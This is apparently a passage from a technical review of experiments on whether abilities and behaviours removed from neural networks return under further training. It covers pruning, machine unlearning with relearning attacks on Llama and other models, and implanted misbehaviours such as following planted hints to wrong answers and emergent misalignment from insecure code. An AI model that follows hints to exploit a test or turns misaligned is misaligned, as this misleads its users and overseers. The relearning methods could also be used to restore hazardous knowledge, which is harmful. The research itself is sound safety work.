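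Plaut was modelling patients such as a postal worker with a brain injury, whom Coltheart and Byng retrained on 12 words with irregular spellings. The patient's score on 12 untreated words of the same kind rose from one to seven. Plaut attributes the difference in the network's recovery to structure. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so practice on one can help with another, but this doesn't happen near the letters because a word's spelling is almost unrelated to its meaning. Some of the rise to 68% could therefore be generalisation. But the two kinds of damage looked equally severe on the reading test and led to very different recoveries, so a low score after removal is a poor guide to how easily a trait will return.

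### Pruning the neurons for place names

Unlike the experiments above, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) aimed the damage at particular concepts. Lo and colleagues used language models that were already small and old at the time. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, to find names in text and label each one as a person, place, organisation or other entity.

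To find the neurons for place names, Lo and colleagues ran the model on sentences in which every word had a label for its meaning. They compared each neuron's average activity on place names with its average activity on other words, and ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same labelling task.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the names that it finds) and is at most 1. Over three runs, mean F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning, then returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. In the one run reported for place names alone, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.941 and later 0.955.

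The pruning removed much more than place names. Places are about 30% of the names in the English test data, so a model that missed every place and labelled everything else as before would still have scored about 0.77 overall. The pruned model scored 0.034, so it could hardly label anything, which isn't surprising after it lost half its neurons. Much of what it recovered must have been its general ability to label names.

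After retraining, more of the neurons most responsive to place names were in earlier layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. But the researchers score each neuron by its rank within the model, so some neurons would score highly even in a model that can't recognise place names. The ranks can therefore only suggest where the recovered ability is located, and the evidence that it recovered comes from the F1 scores.

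Lo and colleagues suggest that the neurons that took over had already responded to words with related meanings. They took the five words that activated each neuron most before pruning and the five that did so after retraining, and measured how similar the two sets were. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two passes of retraining it also responded to "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight its top five still included both original words, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

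Other results weaken this explanation. In DistilGPT2, another small model, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had become strongly tied to place names. When the researchers pruned the neurons for people's names in DistilBERT instead, average similarity after eight passes was only 0.21 in layer 4 and 0.04 in the last layer, below the 0.5 threshold they use for a meaningful relationship. They also warn against drawing definite links.

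As with He and colleagues' hint-following examples, the recovery provides no new evidence about selection, because the labels already show that a top score requires recognising place names.

The model regained most of its performance in two passes through the data, which suggests residue, since that seems too fast for it to have learned place names from nothing. But the original fine-tuning took only three passes, because the model had already learned a great deal about names in pre-training, and that general knowledge may explain the quick recovery better than residue of the fine-tuning does. A useful control would be to prune half of a DistilBERT that had never done the labelling task and train it in the same way. Retraining without any place labels, as Hinton and Plaut left out pairings, would have shown whether the ability returns when nothing rewards it.

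Lo and colleagues did include a control in which they pruned the same number of neurons at random, but they ran it on DistilGPT2, which was much worse at the task to begin with. The mean F1 scores over three runs were:

| Neurons pruned | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

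Random pruning did far more damage than pruning the neurons that the search picked out, so those neurons seem to have mattered less to this model's task than an average neuron. The randomly pruned models gained more in the first two passes of retraining, 0.111 against 0.069, and were behind only because they had started so much lower. These gains don't support Lo and colleagues' conclusion, based on the slower recovery after random pruning, that rapid relearning is specific to concept neurons. Both groups ended above their original scores. The original models had probably not finished learning, so an undamaged model might also have improved with eight more passes.

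### Holding a trait down throughout training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out another limitation of pruning a trained network. Pruning shows what happens when a network loses neurons it trained with, but gives little evidence about whether it had to develop them. DistilBERT, for example, collapsed without its place-name neurons, but after retraining it did nearly as well without them as it originally had with them. Leavitt and Morcos instead suppressed a trait from the start of training and measured the effect on performance.

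Their trait was class selectivity in single units of image-recognition networks. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one category of image, such as goldfish, than to the others. The index they used is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average activity for the others (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to a single category. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks on

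loss = classification loss − α × (average SI)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

Without a penalty, ResNet18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of test images correctly. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the unpenalised networks. Accuracy dropped below the unpenalised level only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. For ResNet20 on a simpler dataset, CIFAR10, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, while cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried.

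Ordinary training therefore produces more selectivity than these networks need. If someone removed selectivity from a trained network and then resumed training with the ordinary loss, it would quite likely come back. Leavitt and Morcos never tested this by switching off the penalty. Such a return would not show that good classification depends on the levels of selectivity that ordinary training produces, because their results already rule that out. In the terms used earlier, selectivity looks like a favoured trait rather than a required one.

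Training might have satisfied the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. They had also exempted the output layer from the penalty, because a classifier's outputs have to differ between categories. Class selectivity is therefore required somewhere in the network, even if not in most individual units.

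The accuracy figures also come from test images, while training minimises the loss on training images. A penalty can easily improve test accuracy while increasing the training loss. The experiment shows that networks can do without much of their selectivity and still classify new images well, which is weaker than showing that the training objective has an optimum without the trait.

### Traces of training order

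A network that fully regains a removed ability may still differ internally from one with a different training history. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started from the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two sets in the reverse order. Networks trained this way tend to forget the first set while learning the second. Both networks then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order, which restored whatever they had forgotten.

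Mutlu measured the remaining internal difference with a history score, which is 1 minus the average similarity of the two networks' activity in two layers, so zero means perfect agreement on the similarity measure. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both above 97%. These 16 pairs had an average history score of 0.139 at that point, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers to about 3% of the test images.

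In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. Average accuracies at those points were 98.5% and 98.3%. The difference clearly wasn't disappearing, but Mutlu doesn't claim that it grows, since five pairs are too few to establish that. Mutlu had reset the optimiser before the shared training, so the difference must have come through the weights and not the optimiser's running averages.

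A persistent internal difference like this need not affect the networks' behavior in any way that matters. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new classifiers on their internal activity. With 500 labelled examples per digit, accuracy was practically equal for the two histories. With 50, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first had an advantage of about 0.6 percentage points. This small advantage is also the best evidence that the order of training has a consistent effect. The history score shows only that two networks differ, and all of Mutlu's pairs had opposite histories, so networks with the same history but a slightly different sequence of examples might differ just as much.

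The trace may survive partly in units that are inactive during retraining. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit passes back no gradient while it is inactive, so later training can't easily change it. In another experiment, Mutlu replaced these units with leaky ReLU units, which always pass back some gradient, and compared the two types at the same learning rate. After 50,000 shared updates, the average history score was 0.115 with leaky units and 0.155 with ordinary ones. The score was lower with leaky units in all five pairs, but with so few pairs the difference wasn't statistically significant.

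## Experiments that unlearn knowledge and then relearn it

Lo and colleagues' DistilBERT regained its place-name labels in two passes through the data, but it is hard to say whether that is fast. Relearning speed is evidence of residue only when there is something to compare it with. Psychologists faced this problem in the nineteenth century, and machine-learning researchers have since found several ways to address it.

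### Savings and the anamnesis index

Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart, waited, and then learned them again. His savings score is the share of the original effort that he was spared the second time:

savings = (effort of first learning − effort of relearning) / effort of first learning

If a learner needed 20 repetitions to memorize a list and 12 to relearn it a week later, the savings are 8/20, or 40%. The savings score can be well above zero even when the learner can't recall a single syllable before relearning, so it can detect memory that a recall test misses.

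Savings are difficult to calculate for a language model, because nobody knows how much training a single fact took during pre-training. Chundawat and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, use a second network as the baseline instead. Their anamnesis index (the Greek word means recollection) is

index = relearning steps for the unlearned model / relearning steps for a model trained from scratch without the data

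Both counts stop when accuracy on the forgotten data comes within a set margin of the original model's accuracy. If the unlearned model needs 30 steps and the clean one needs 150, the index is 30/150, or 0.2. Complete removal should give an index of about 1. An index above 1 means that the unlearned model needs more steps than a model that never had the data, so its earlier training still affects it.

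The clean model is a better baseline than the first learning because it has the same general knowledge as the unlearned one. But producing it means repeating all of pre-training, which is rarely affordable for a large language model. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that many relearning tests therefore have no reliable baseline, and that whether information was hidden or gone can't be determined from the number of steps alone. Some methods also aim to slow fine-tuning, so they would lengthen the relearning time even if they removed nothing.

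### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, the training text would have contained the other year, and the trained weights would be slightly different. Removal is complete if the weights after unlearning no longer differ in any predictable way:

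I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. The definition only suits questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as a choice between two neighbouring years.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real network, so they estimated it by retraining. They unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157 that could not be worked out from the 628. If the model then answered much better than chance, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Hinton and Plaut used left-out pairings for the same reason, but here the damage was deliberate and affected both the retrained and the tested facts. If unlearning had only made a whole class of facts harder to reach,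 practice on some of them could make the rest accessible again.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The facts came from three sets of questions, on the years of twentieth-century events, on general exam subjects and on hazardous knowledge. The researchers unlearned them as plain sentences, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They compared three methods:

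- Gradient difference runs gradient ascent on the facts to forget and ordinary training on text to keep.
- RMU disturbs the model's internal activity on the unwanted material and preserves it elsewhere.
- The third method trains the model on incorrect answers.

They chose the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to keep fell by no more than 5%.

Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the tested facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, it was at least 88% with every method. The original model needs the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions might improve any model's score. Guessing inflates the recovery rate a little. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. With four options, guessing alone gives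 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 45.4 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%.

The argument depends on the tested facts being independent of the retrained ones, and Deeb and Roger checked this using invented people with random birth years. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of these birth years, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. Because this was the best result they could get, it is only weak evidence of above-chance performance. The real facts have no such check, since any available language model will have been trained on text about the twentieth century. Their independence depends on how the researchers selected and grouped the questions.

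When the researchers taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, close to what the model reached without ever seeing the birthdays. The same two methods had left most of the pre-trained facts recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. If they are right, model organisms make removal look easier than it would be for a trait acquired in pre-training.

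They also ran the test on a network that they knew still contained the information. They taught birthdays to the first half of its layers, froze those layers, and did the unlearning by changing only the second half. They required the model to keep other birthdays so that it would hide only the unwanted ones. Accuracy on the unwanted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%. Retraining also overcame RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning, but only after a wider search over learning rates and training lengths.

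A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The design also requires a trait that can be split into independent parts. Deeb and Roger note that it can't easily test whether a skill such as coding has been removed. A habit such as flattery presents the same difficulty, since examples that restore part of the habit would also teach the rest.

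### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) were also concerned in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that relearning tests often supply the answers. They mention a study that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, which answer some of the study's test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. They left the answers out of their own relearning texts.

One experiment used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten invented authors. One book by each author was held out for the test, and the model relearned only from pairs that didn't mention it. One author's books included "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Given a prompt that named the first and left the second blank, the unlearned model filled in "Tensor Law". After relearning from pairs that mentioned only the first book, it filled in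 "Le Petit Sultan". That title came from an invented biography and wasn't in the relearning pairs, so residue of the original training is by far the most likely source.

A similar experiment removed Harry Potter material from Llama-2-7b. The relearning text excluded every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", yet the model's answer to a question about the character changed from "Emily" back to "Hermione Granger". This evidence is less specific, because the name probably appeared many times in the pre-training data, not just in the material the researchers added and then tried to remove.

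In both experiments, relearning recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. In the experiment with invented authors, success rose at first but declined after about 40 relearning steps, whichever unlearned version the researchers started from. A trait with a payoff advantage should have kept growing, so this rise and fall looks more like the brief recoveries in Harvey and Stone's networks.

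Hu and colleagues studied the mechanism with lists of common first names. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b until it had memorised the lists, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, and then unlearned until the model never produced the pair. The relearning text stopped at "Anthony" each time, so it never showed which name came next. They then gave the model 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair:

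| Relearning steps | Pair in the lists once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The column for a single appearance is the closest thing here to a never-trained control. It suggests that relearning on "Anthony" doesn't produce "Mark" unless the original training had associated the two names. Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning lowers the probability of each word in a text but leaves the associations between words in place. As relearning made "Anthony" more likely, "Mark" became more likely to follow it, even though no relearning example contained "Mark".

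Relearning on English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, compared with 20% of the time for a list of women's names and 9% for both gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony". Without relearning, the rate was zero. So even gibberish may have had a small effect, as one would expect if almost any training can disturb a suppression, but related text was far more effective.

Hu and colleagues also tried to recover passages from a Harry Potter novel that a model had memorised and then unlearned. Training the model on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4, was enough to bring its completions closer to the original. They measured this with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning That Lasts* that ROUGE-L can score a false sentence above a true one. Compared with the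 correct sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the false sentence "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the true sentence "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5. Some of the improvement on the novel could therefore have come from more fluent sentences about the right characters, but Hu and colleagues also give examples in which the relearned model reproduced the text word for word.

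### Forgotten, retained and unrelated data

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared three kinds of relearning data directly. They used gradient ascent to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forgotten data fell from 78.90% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the forgotten data, on data it was supposed to retain, or on unrelated text. The table shows its accuracy on the forgotten data, with the amount of relearning data as a percentage of the size of the forgotten set:

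| Amount of relearning data | Forgotten data | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

The recovery in the right-hand column, after training on unrelated text, may not come only from forgotten knowledge returning, because gradient ascent had probably damaged much more than that knowledge. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retained data fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39.6% to zero. A model in this state can hardly produce sensible text, and training on unrelated text could restore that general ability. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would presumably also score well above zero on them, and without its score it's impossible to say how much of the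 65.66% was specific to the forgotten data.

The left-hand column has a different weakness. Relearning on part of the forgotten set could teach patterns that the rest of the set shares, since abstracts resemble one another, as do pieces of code, much more than random birthdays do. When the model relearns on the full set, it trains on the same data it is tested on. In several other runs, accuracy ended above its original level, reaching 83.8% in one case. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning improves the model's internal representations, but an extra round of training on the same data might have helped the original model too.

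Attempts to recover the knowledge without retraining almost completely failed. Rewording the prompts, using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), giving the model five examples from the forgotten set and reducing the precision of its weights all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. Retraining on the forgotten data restored accuracy to 78.21%. A trait can therefore stay absent under varied prompting and still be easy to train back.

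The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate. With 100 requests, relearning on the forgotten data restored accuracy to about 80% at rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it reached only 2.1%, and accuracy on the retained data stayed at 1.8%. The network was too damaged to relearn at that rate, so this failure should not be counted as successful removal.

Xu and colleagues could tell these cases apart before relearning by measuring how far the network's average internal activity had shifted. The shift was 9.6 and 11.5 at the two lower rates and 133 at the highest. However, no single threshold works for every model. Qwen3-14B recovered after a shift of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to recover after a shift of 34.

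### Removals that last

Some removals are harder to reverse and don't severely damage the model. Xu and colleagues combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten data fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. In another run, half as much retained data raised it from 37.8% to 46.9%. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because these tests didn't use the forgotten data itself. In their main experiments, a tenth of that data had been enough to undo removal.

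Singh and colleagues report the strongest result for a method that edits an existing model. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to the questions it should forget, while matching the original model's outputs on related questions. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

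where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of mismatch. The choice affects how hard training pushes at the start. If the model gives probability q to the next word of "No idea", the total size of the push on its logits is 2(1 − q) with KL and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At q = 0.001, these come to about 2 and 0.007. KL therefore changes the model sharply at first, when the term that protects other knowledge is still zero and can't resist. JensUn starts gently, and so training can continue for longer without doing as much damage.

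The main test used 100 questions about five historical events, among them the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. A fact counted as forgotten only if Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed every paraphrase of the question, with and without other questions and answers placed before it. By this standard, the original model answered 76% of the questions. Singh and colleagues then gave each unlearned model 600 updates of further training, either on unrelated general-knowledge questions or on questions about related events, such as other volcanic eruptions. With 400 steps of unlearning, the percentages of forgotten questions answered were:

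| Method | After unlearning | After relearning on unrelated questions | After relearning on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The length of unlearning also mattered. After either 200 or 400 steps of JensUn, the model answered none of the questions, but relearning on related questions restored 23% of the answers in the 200-step version.

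RMU does much better here than in Deeb and Roger's experiments, where at least 88% of the accuracy returned. The relearning data probably explain much of the difference. Deeb and Roger retrained on facts they had unlearned, which directly reverses the removal, while the questions in this table were never unlearned. The models and tests also differ, so the percentages aren't comparable.

Singh and colleagues also gave JensUn a harder test, closer to Deeb and Roger's. They retrained the model on all the questions about two of the events and tested it on the other three. It correctly answered 3 of 60 held-out questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The last figure is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 26%, so some residue may well remain. In another experiment, they unlearned the 20 Salem questions and retrained on some of them. The model correctly answered 0 of the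 other 18 after retraining on 2, 1 of the other 15 after retraining on 5, and 1 of the other 10 after retraining on 10.

These results are impressive, but they don't prove that the facts are gone. JensUn teaches a refusal that might be tied separately to each event, in which case retraining on Krakatoa would do little to remove the refusal about Salem. The Salem experiment makes this less likely because its retraining stayed within a single event, but the experiment is very small. Singh and colleagues also tested no model above 8 billion parameters. They credit JensUn's success partly to making smaller changes than its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that lasting removal needs substantial changes inside the network. Comparing internal activity before and after JensUn would help settle this.

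A more drastic approach is to keep the unwanted material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pre-training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training. Because filtering removes nothing from a trained model, anything a filtered model picks up later is new learning, which makes it the clean baseline that the anamnesis index requires. However, the filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

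Distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, is an approach that needs less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a model that had never had that ability. A few steps of fine-tuning could still bring the ability back. When they instead trained a randomly initialised student to imitate an unlearned model, the student acquired the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted one much more slowly. How easily the ability returned therefore depended on whether the student's own weights had once supported it, not just on how well the student imitated a clean model.

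Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise that partly randomises an unlearned model's weights before distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute to produce. The comparison used small-scale language and arithmetic tasks, so the compute saved may differ for a large model.

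### Why relearning speed says little about the objective

Even an ideal relearning test reveals little about selection. In the replicator model, the unlearned and clean models' relearning times are both inversely proportional to the same payoff advantage, D, so D cancels from the anamnesis index. If the trait starts in 1% of the unlearned model's answers and in one in a million of the clean model's, the index is 0.33 for any D. D also cancels under plain policy gradient, but the index is about 0.0001 with the same starting rates, so values from different learning rules aren't comparable.

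Without a baseline, the number of steps a trait takes to return depends on both D and how the trait was removed, and the experiments suggest that the removal can have a large effect. Singh and colleagues gave four unlearned models the same further training on related questions, and the models then answered between 3% and 53% of the forgotten questions. The training objective was identical for all four and rewarded none of the forgotten answers. When a few examples bring a trait back, the speed therefore mostly reflects how well the trait was removed.

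Knowledge that fails to return can be just as uninformative. The model that Xu and colleagues wrecked at the highest learning rate kept scoring close to zero, even though the objective rewarded the missing knowledge as directly as possible.

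## Experiments that implant a behaviour, remove it and train again

Implanted behaviours are easier to study than pre-trained facts because researchers add them to a finished model and still have a copy from before the implant to use as a clean baseline. Training a comparable model without a particular pre-trained fact is rarely practical.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two model organisms. One follows planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. The other is GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. These examples contain no harmful advice, but the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. To measure it, the researchers ask eight open-ended questions 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini scores each answer from 0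 to 100 on how well it fits human values, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. The misalignment rate was 1.5% before the fine-tuning and 29.5% after it.

They tried to remove both faults with SFT, GRPO and a method of their own, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL). Against hint-following, SFT used 1,000 hinted questions with honest working and correct answers. Broad misalignment has no cue to target, so SFT against it used 500 safe answers to everyday questions. PEARL is a variant of GRPO that also takes bad answers from the organism, cuts them off at random points and has the current model continue them. The reward depends only on the continuation, so the model practises recovering from a bad start. Ordinary GRPO gives little such practice once bad starts become rare.

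### Further training on unrelated data

After each removal, He and colleagues trained the models on 6,000 worked solutions, half in mathematics and half in programming, with no planted hints. The rise from 6.0% to 11.5% on GPT-OSS-20B came from the single runs that He and colleagues first published, in which the rate after PEARL went from 1.7% to 3.8%. The averages over three random seeds are very similar:

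| Model | Removal method | Before reasoning data | After reasoning data | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 26.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 3.9% | 4.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 74.8% | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | PEARL | 1.6% | 4.0% | 19.8% |

The rise on GPT-OSS-20B is now harder to attribute to chance, because the rate went up after all three removals, each time by more than the spread between seeds. But the test still has only 200 questions, and the base model scored 26.1% in one part of the work and 32.6% in another, on what He and colleagues describe as the same evaluation. A difference of five or six points is about the smallest this test could be expected to detect.

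On the log-odds scale of the replicator model, however, the rise was 0.69 after both SFT and GRPO and 0.74 after PEARL, so the odds of following a hint roughly doubled in each case. The reasoning data seem to have affected all three models by about the same amount, and PEARL's lower final rate comes from its lower starting level. These figures give no evidence that PEARL slowed the trait's growth under unrelated training.

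The results on GPT-OSS-20B still don't show whether the implanted habit revived or the model drifted towards the base model's behaviour, because the rate stopped at less than half of the base model's 26.1%. A rate above 26.1% would have been evidence against drift.

GRPO had failed to remove Qwen3-4B's habit, but training on the reasoning data then cut its exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2%, far below the base model's 19.8%. The Qwen models started at 1.6%, 3.9% and 74.8%, and all finished between 4.0% and 5.2%. The reasoning data therefore seem to bring the exploit rate to a particular level regardless of earlier training. If they also do this on GPT-OSS-20B, part of the rise there could be movement towards such a level rather than an effect of the old habit or the base model's behaviour.

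The most useful additional control would be a base model given the honest-answer training and then the reasoning data, but never the cheating data. If its exploit rate also doubled, the rise would not depend on the implant. Training the base model on the reasoning data alone would show what exploit rate that data produces by itself.

A probe by He and colleagues looks for residue more directly. They asked GPT-4o-mini which answer a model's reasoning pointed to before the model stated its final choice. Among the organism's correct final answers, 33% followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. After every removal method they tested, the figure was 7% or less. This makes it less likely that training corrected only the final letter and left the cheating in the reasoning. However, the probe used only 30 questions, and it can only detect a tendency visible in the written reasoning.

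Broad misalignment didn't return under the reasoning data. When SFT had been used to remove it, the misalignment rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. The rate rose from 0.25% to 0.38% after removal with GRPO, a difference of one answer in 800. Unrelated training can therefore weaken what remains of an implanted trait, but whether it does seems to depend on the trait and the model.

### Retraining on the data that taught the behaviour

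When He and colleagues retrained GPT-OSS-20B on the original cheating examples, hint-following came back much more strongly:

| Removal method | Before retraining | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

After SFT and GRPO, the rate passed the base model's 26.1%, so drift towards the base model can't account for all of the return. The retraining examples can account for it, because they show a model following hints. As in the unrelated training, PEARL's advantage is mainly that the rate starts lower. Over the first 2,000 retraining examples, the log-odds rose by 2.6 after PEARL and 2.2 after SFT. On Qwen3-4B, SFT was the more durable method at 2,000 examples.

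The insecure code allows a better test of residue. The loss rewards only the imitation of flawed programs and never scores answers to open-ended questions, so broad misalignment is a correlated trait and its return is not simple copying. As a control, He and colleagues also trained the base model, which had never had the trait, on the same code. If the removals had left an important residue of misalignment, the cleaned models should have become misaligned faster than the base model did.

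With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this is what happened at first. After 500 examples, the model cleaned with SFT had a misalignment rate of 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the base model. By 2,000 examples the order had reversed, with 7.4% for the cleaned model and 16.3% for the base model. He and colleagues later had three other models judge the answers as well. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

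| Judge | Base, 500 examples | Cleaned, 500 examples | Base, 18,000 examples | Cleaned, 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 9.6 | 29.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.6 | 13.9 | 31.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 15.1 | 30.3 | 13.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 48.0 | 19.8 | 29.1 | 13.3 |

Two judges rated the cleaned model as more misaligned than the base model early in training, but the other two found the opposite, so the early result is poor evidence of residue. The later result is much firmer, since all four judges rated the base model about twice as misaligned as the cleaned one after 18,000 examples. The cleaned model therefore relearned high levels of misalignment more slowly than the base model learned them, which puts the anamnesis index above 1 for any such level.

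This slower relearning doesn't prove that the removal erased the trait. The cleaned model had also trained on 500 safe answers that the base model never saw, and those could slow its relearning even if traces of the misalignment remained. The results of another removal, which used no safety examples and instead trained the organism to recognise its own summaries of news articles, support this explanation. That model's misalignment rate was 16.8% after 2,000 examples of insecure code and 29.8% after 18,000, practically the same as the base model's 16.3% and 29.5%. The right comparison for the SFT-cleaned model would be a base model trained on the 500 safe answers and then on the insecure code.

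PEARL protected the model much better than SFT or GRPO. Over three seeds, the misalignment rate with PEARL stayed below 2% throughout the 18,000 examples, while it reached 14.8% after SFT and 6.3% after GRPO. PEARL used GPT-4o-mini for both its reward and the test, so the model might have learned to score well only with that judge, but the rate stayed low when He and colleagues changed the judge or the reward model. PEARL also used more samples per question than ordinary GRPO. When both methods used 24, PEARL still had the lower rate after 18,000 examples, at 0.12% against 1.50% for GRPO.

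These models trained on the same insecure code with the same loss, yet their misalignment rates ranged from under 2% to about 30%. The return of broad misalignment therefore depends heavily on the model's history, and training on flawed code doesn't make it inevitable. Showing that the objective has an equally good solution without broad misalignment would also require checking that the PEARL model learned to write insecure code as well as the others did. If it resisted learning from the code examples, its low misalignment would not show that such a solution exists.

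### Cleanup to a baseline, and returns to it

An unfinished technical report from 2026 on removing hidden objectives reached rather different conclusions. The researchers taught language models to use one of three cues in multiple-choice questions: a piece of grading code, a metadata tag or an authority's opinion. The smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, learned to follow the cue almost every time.

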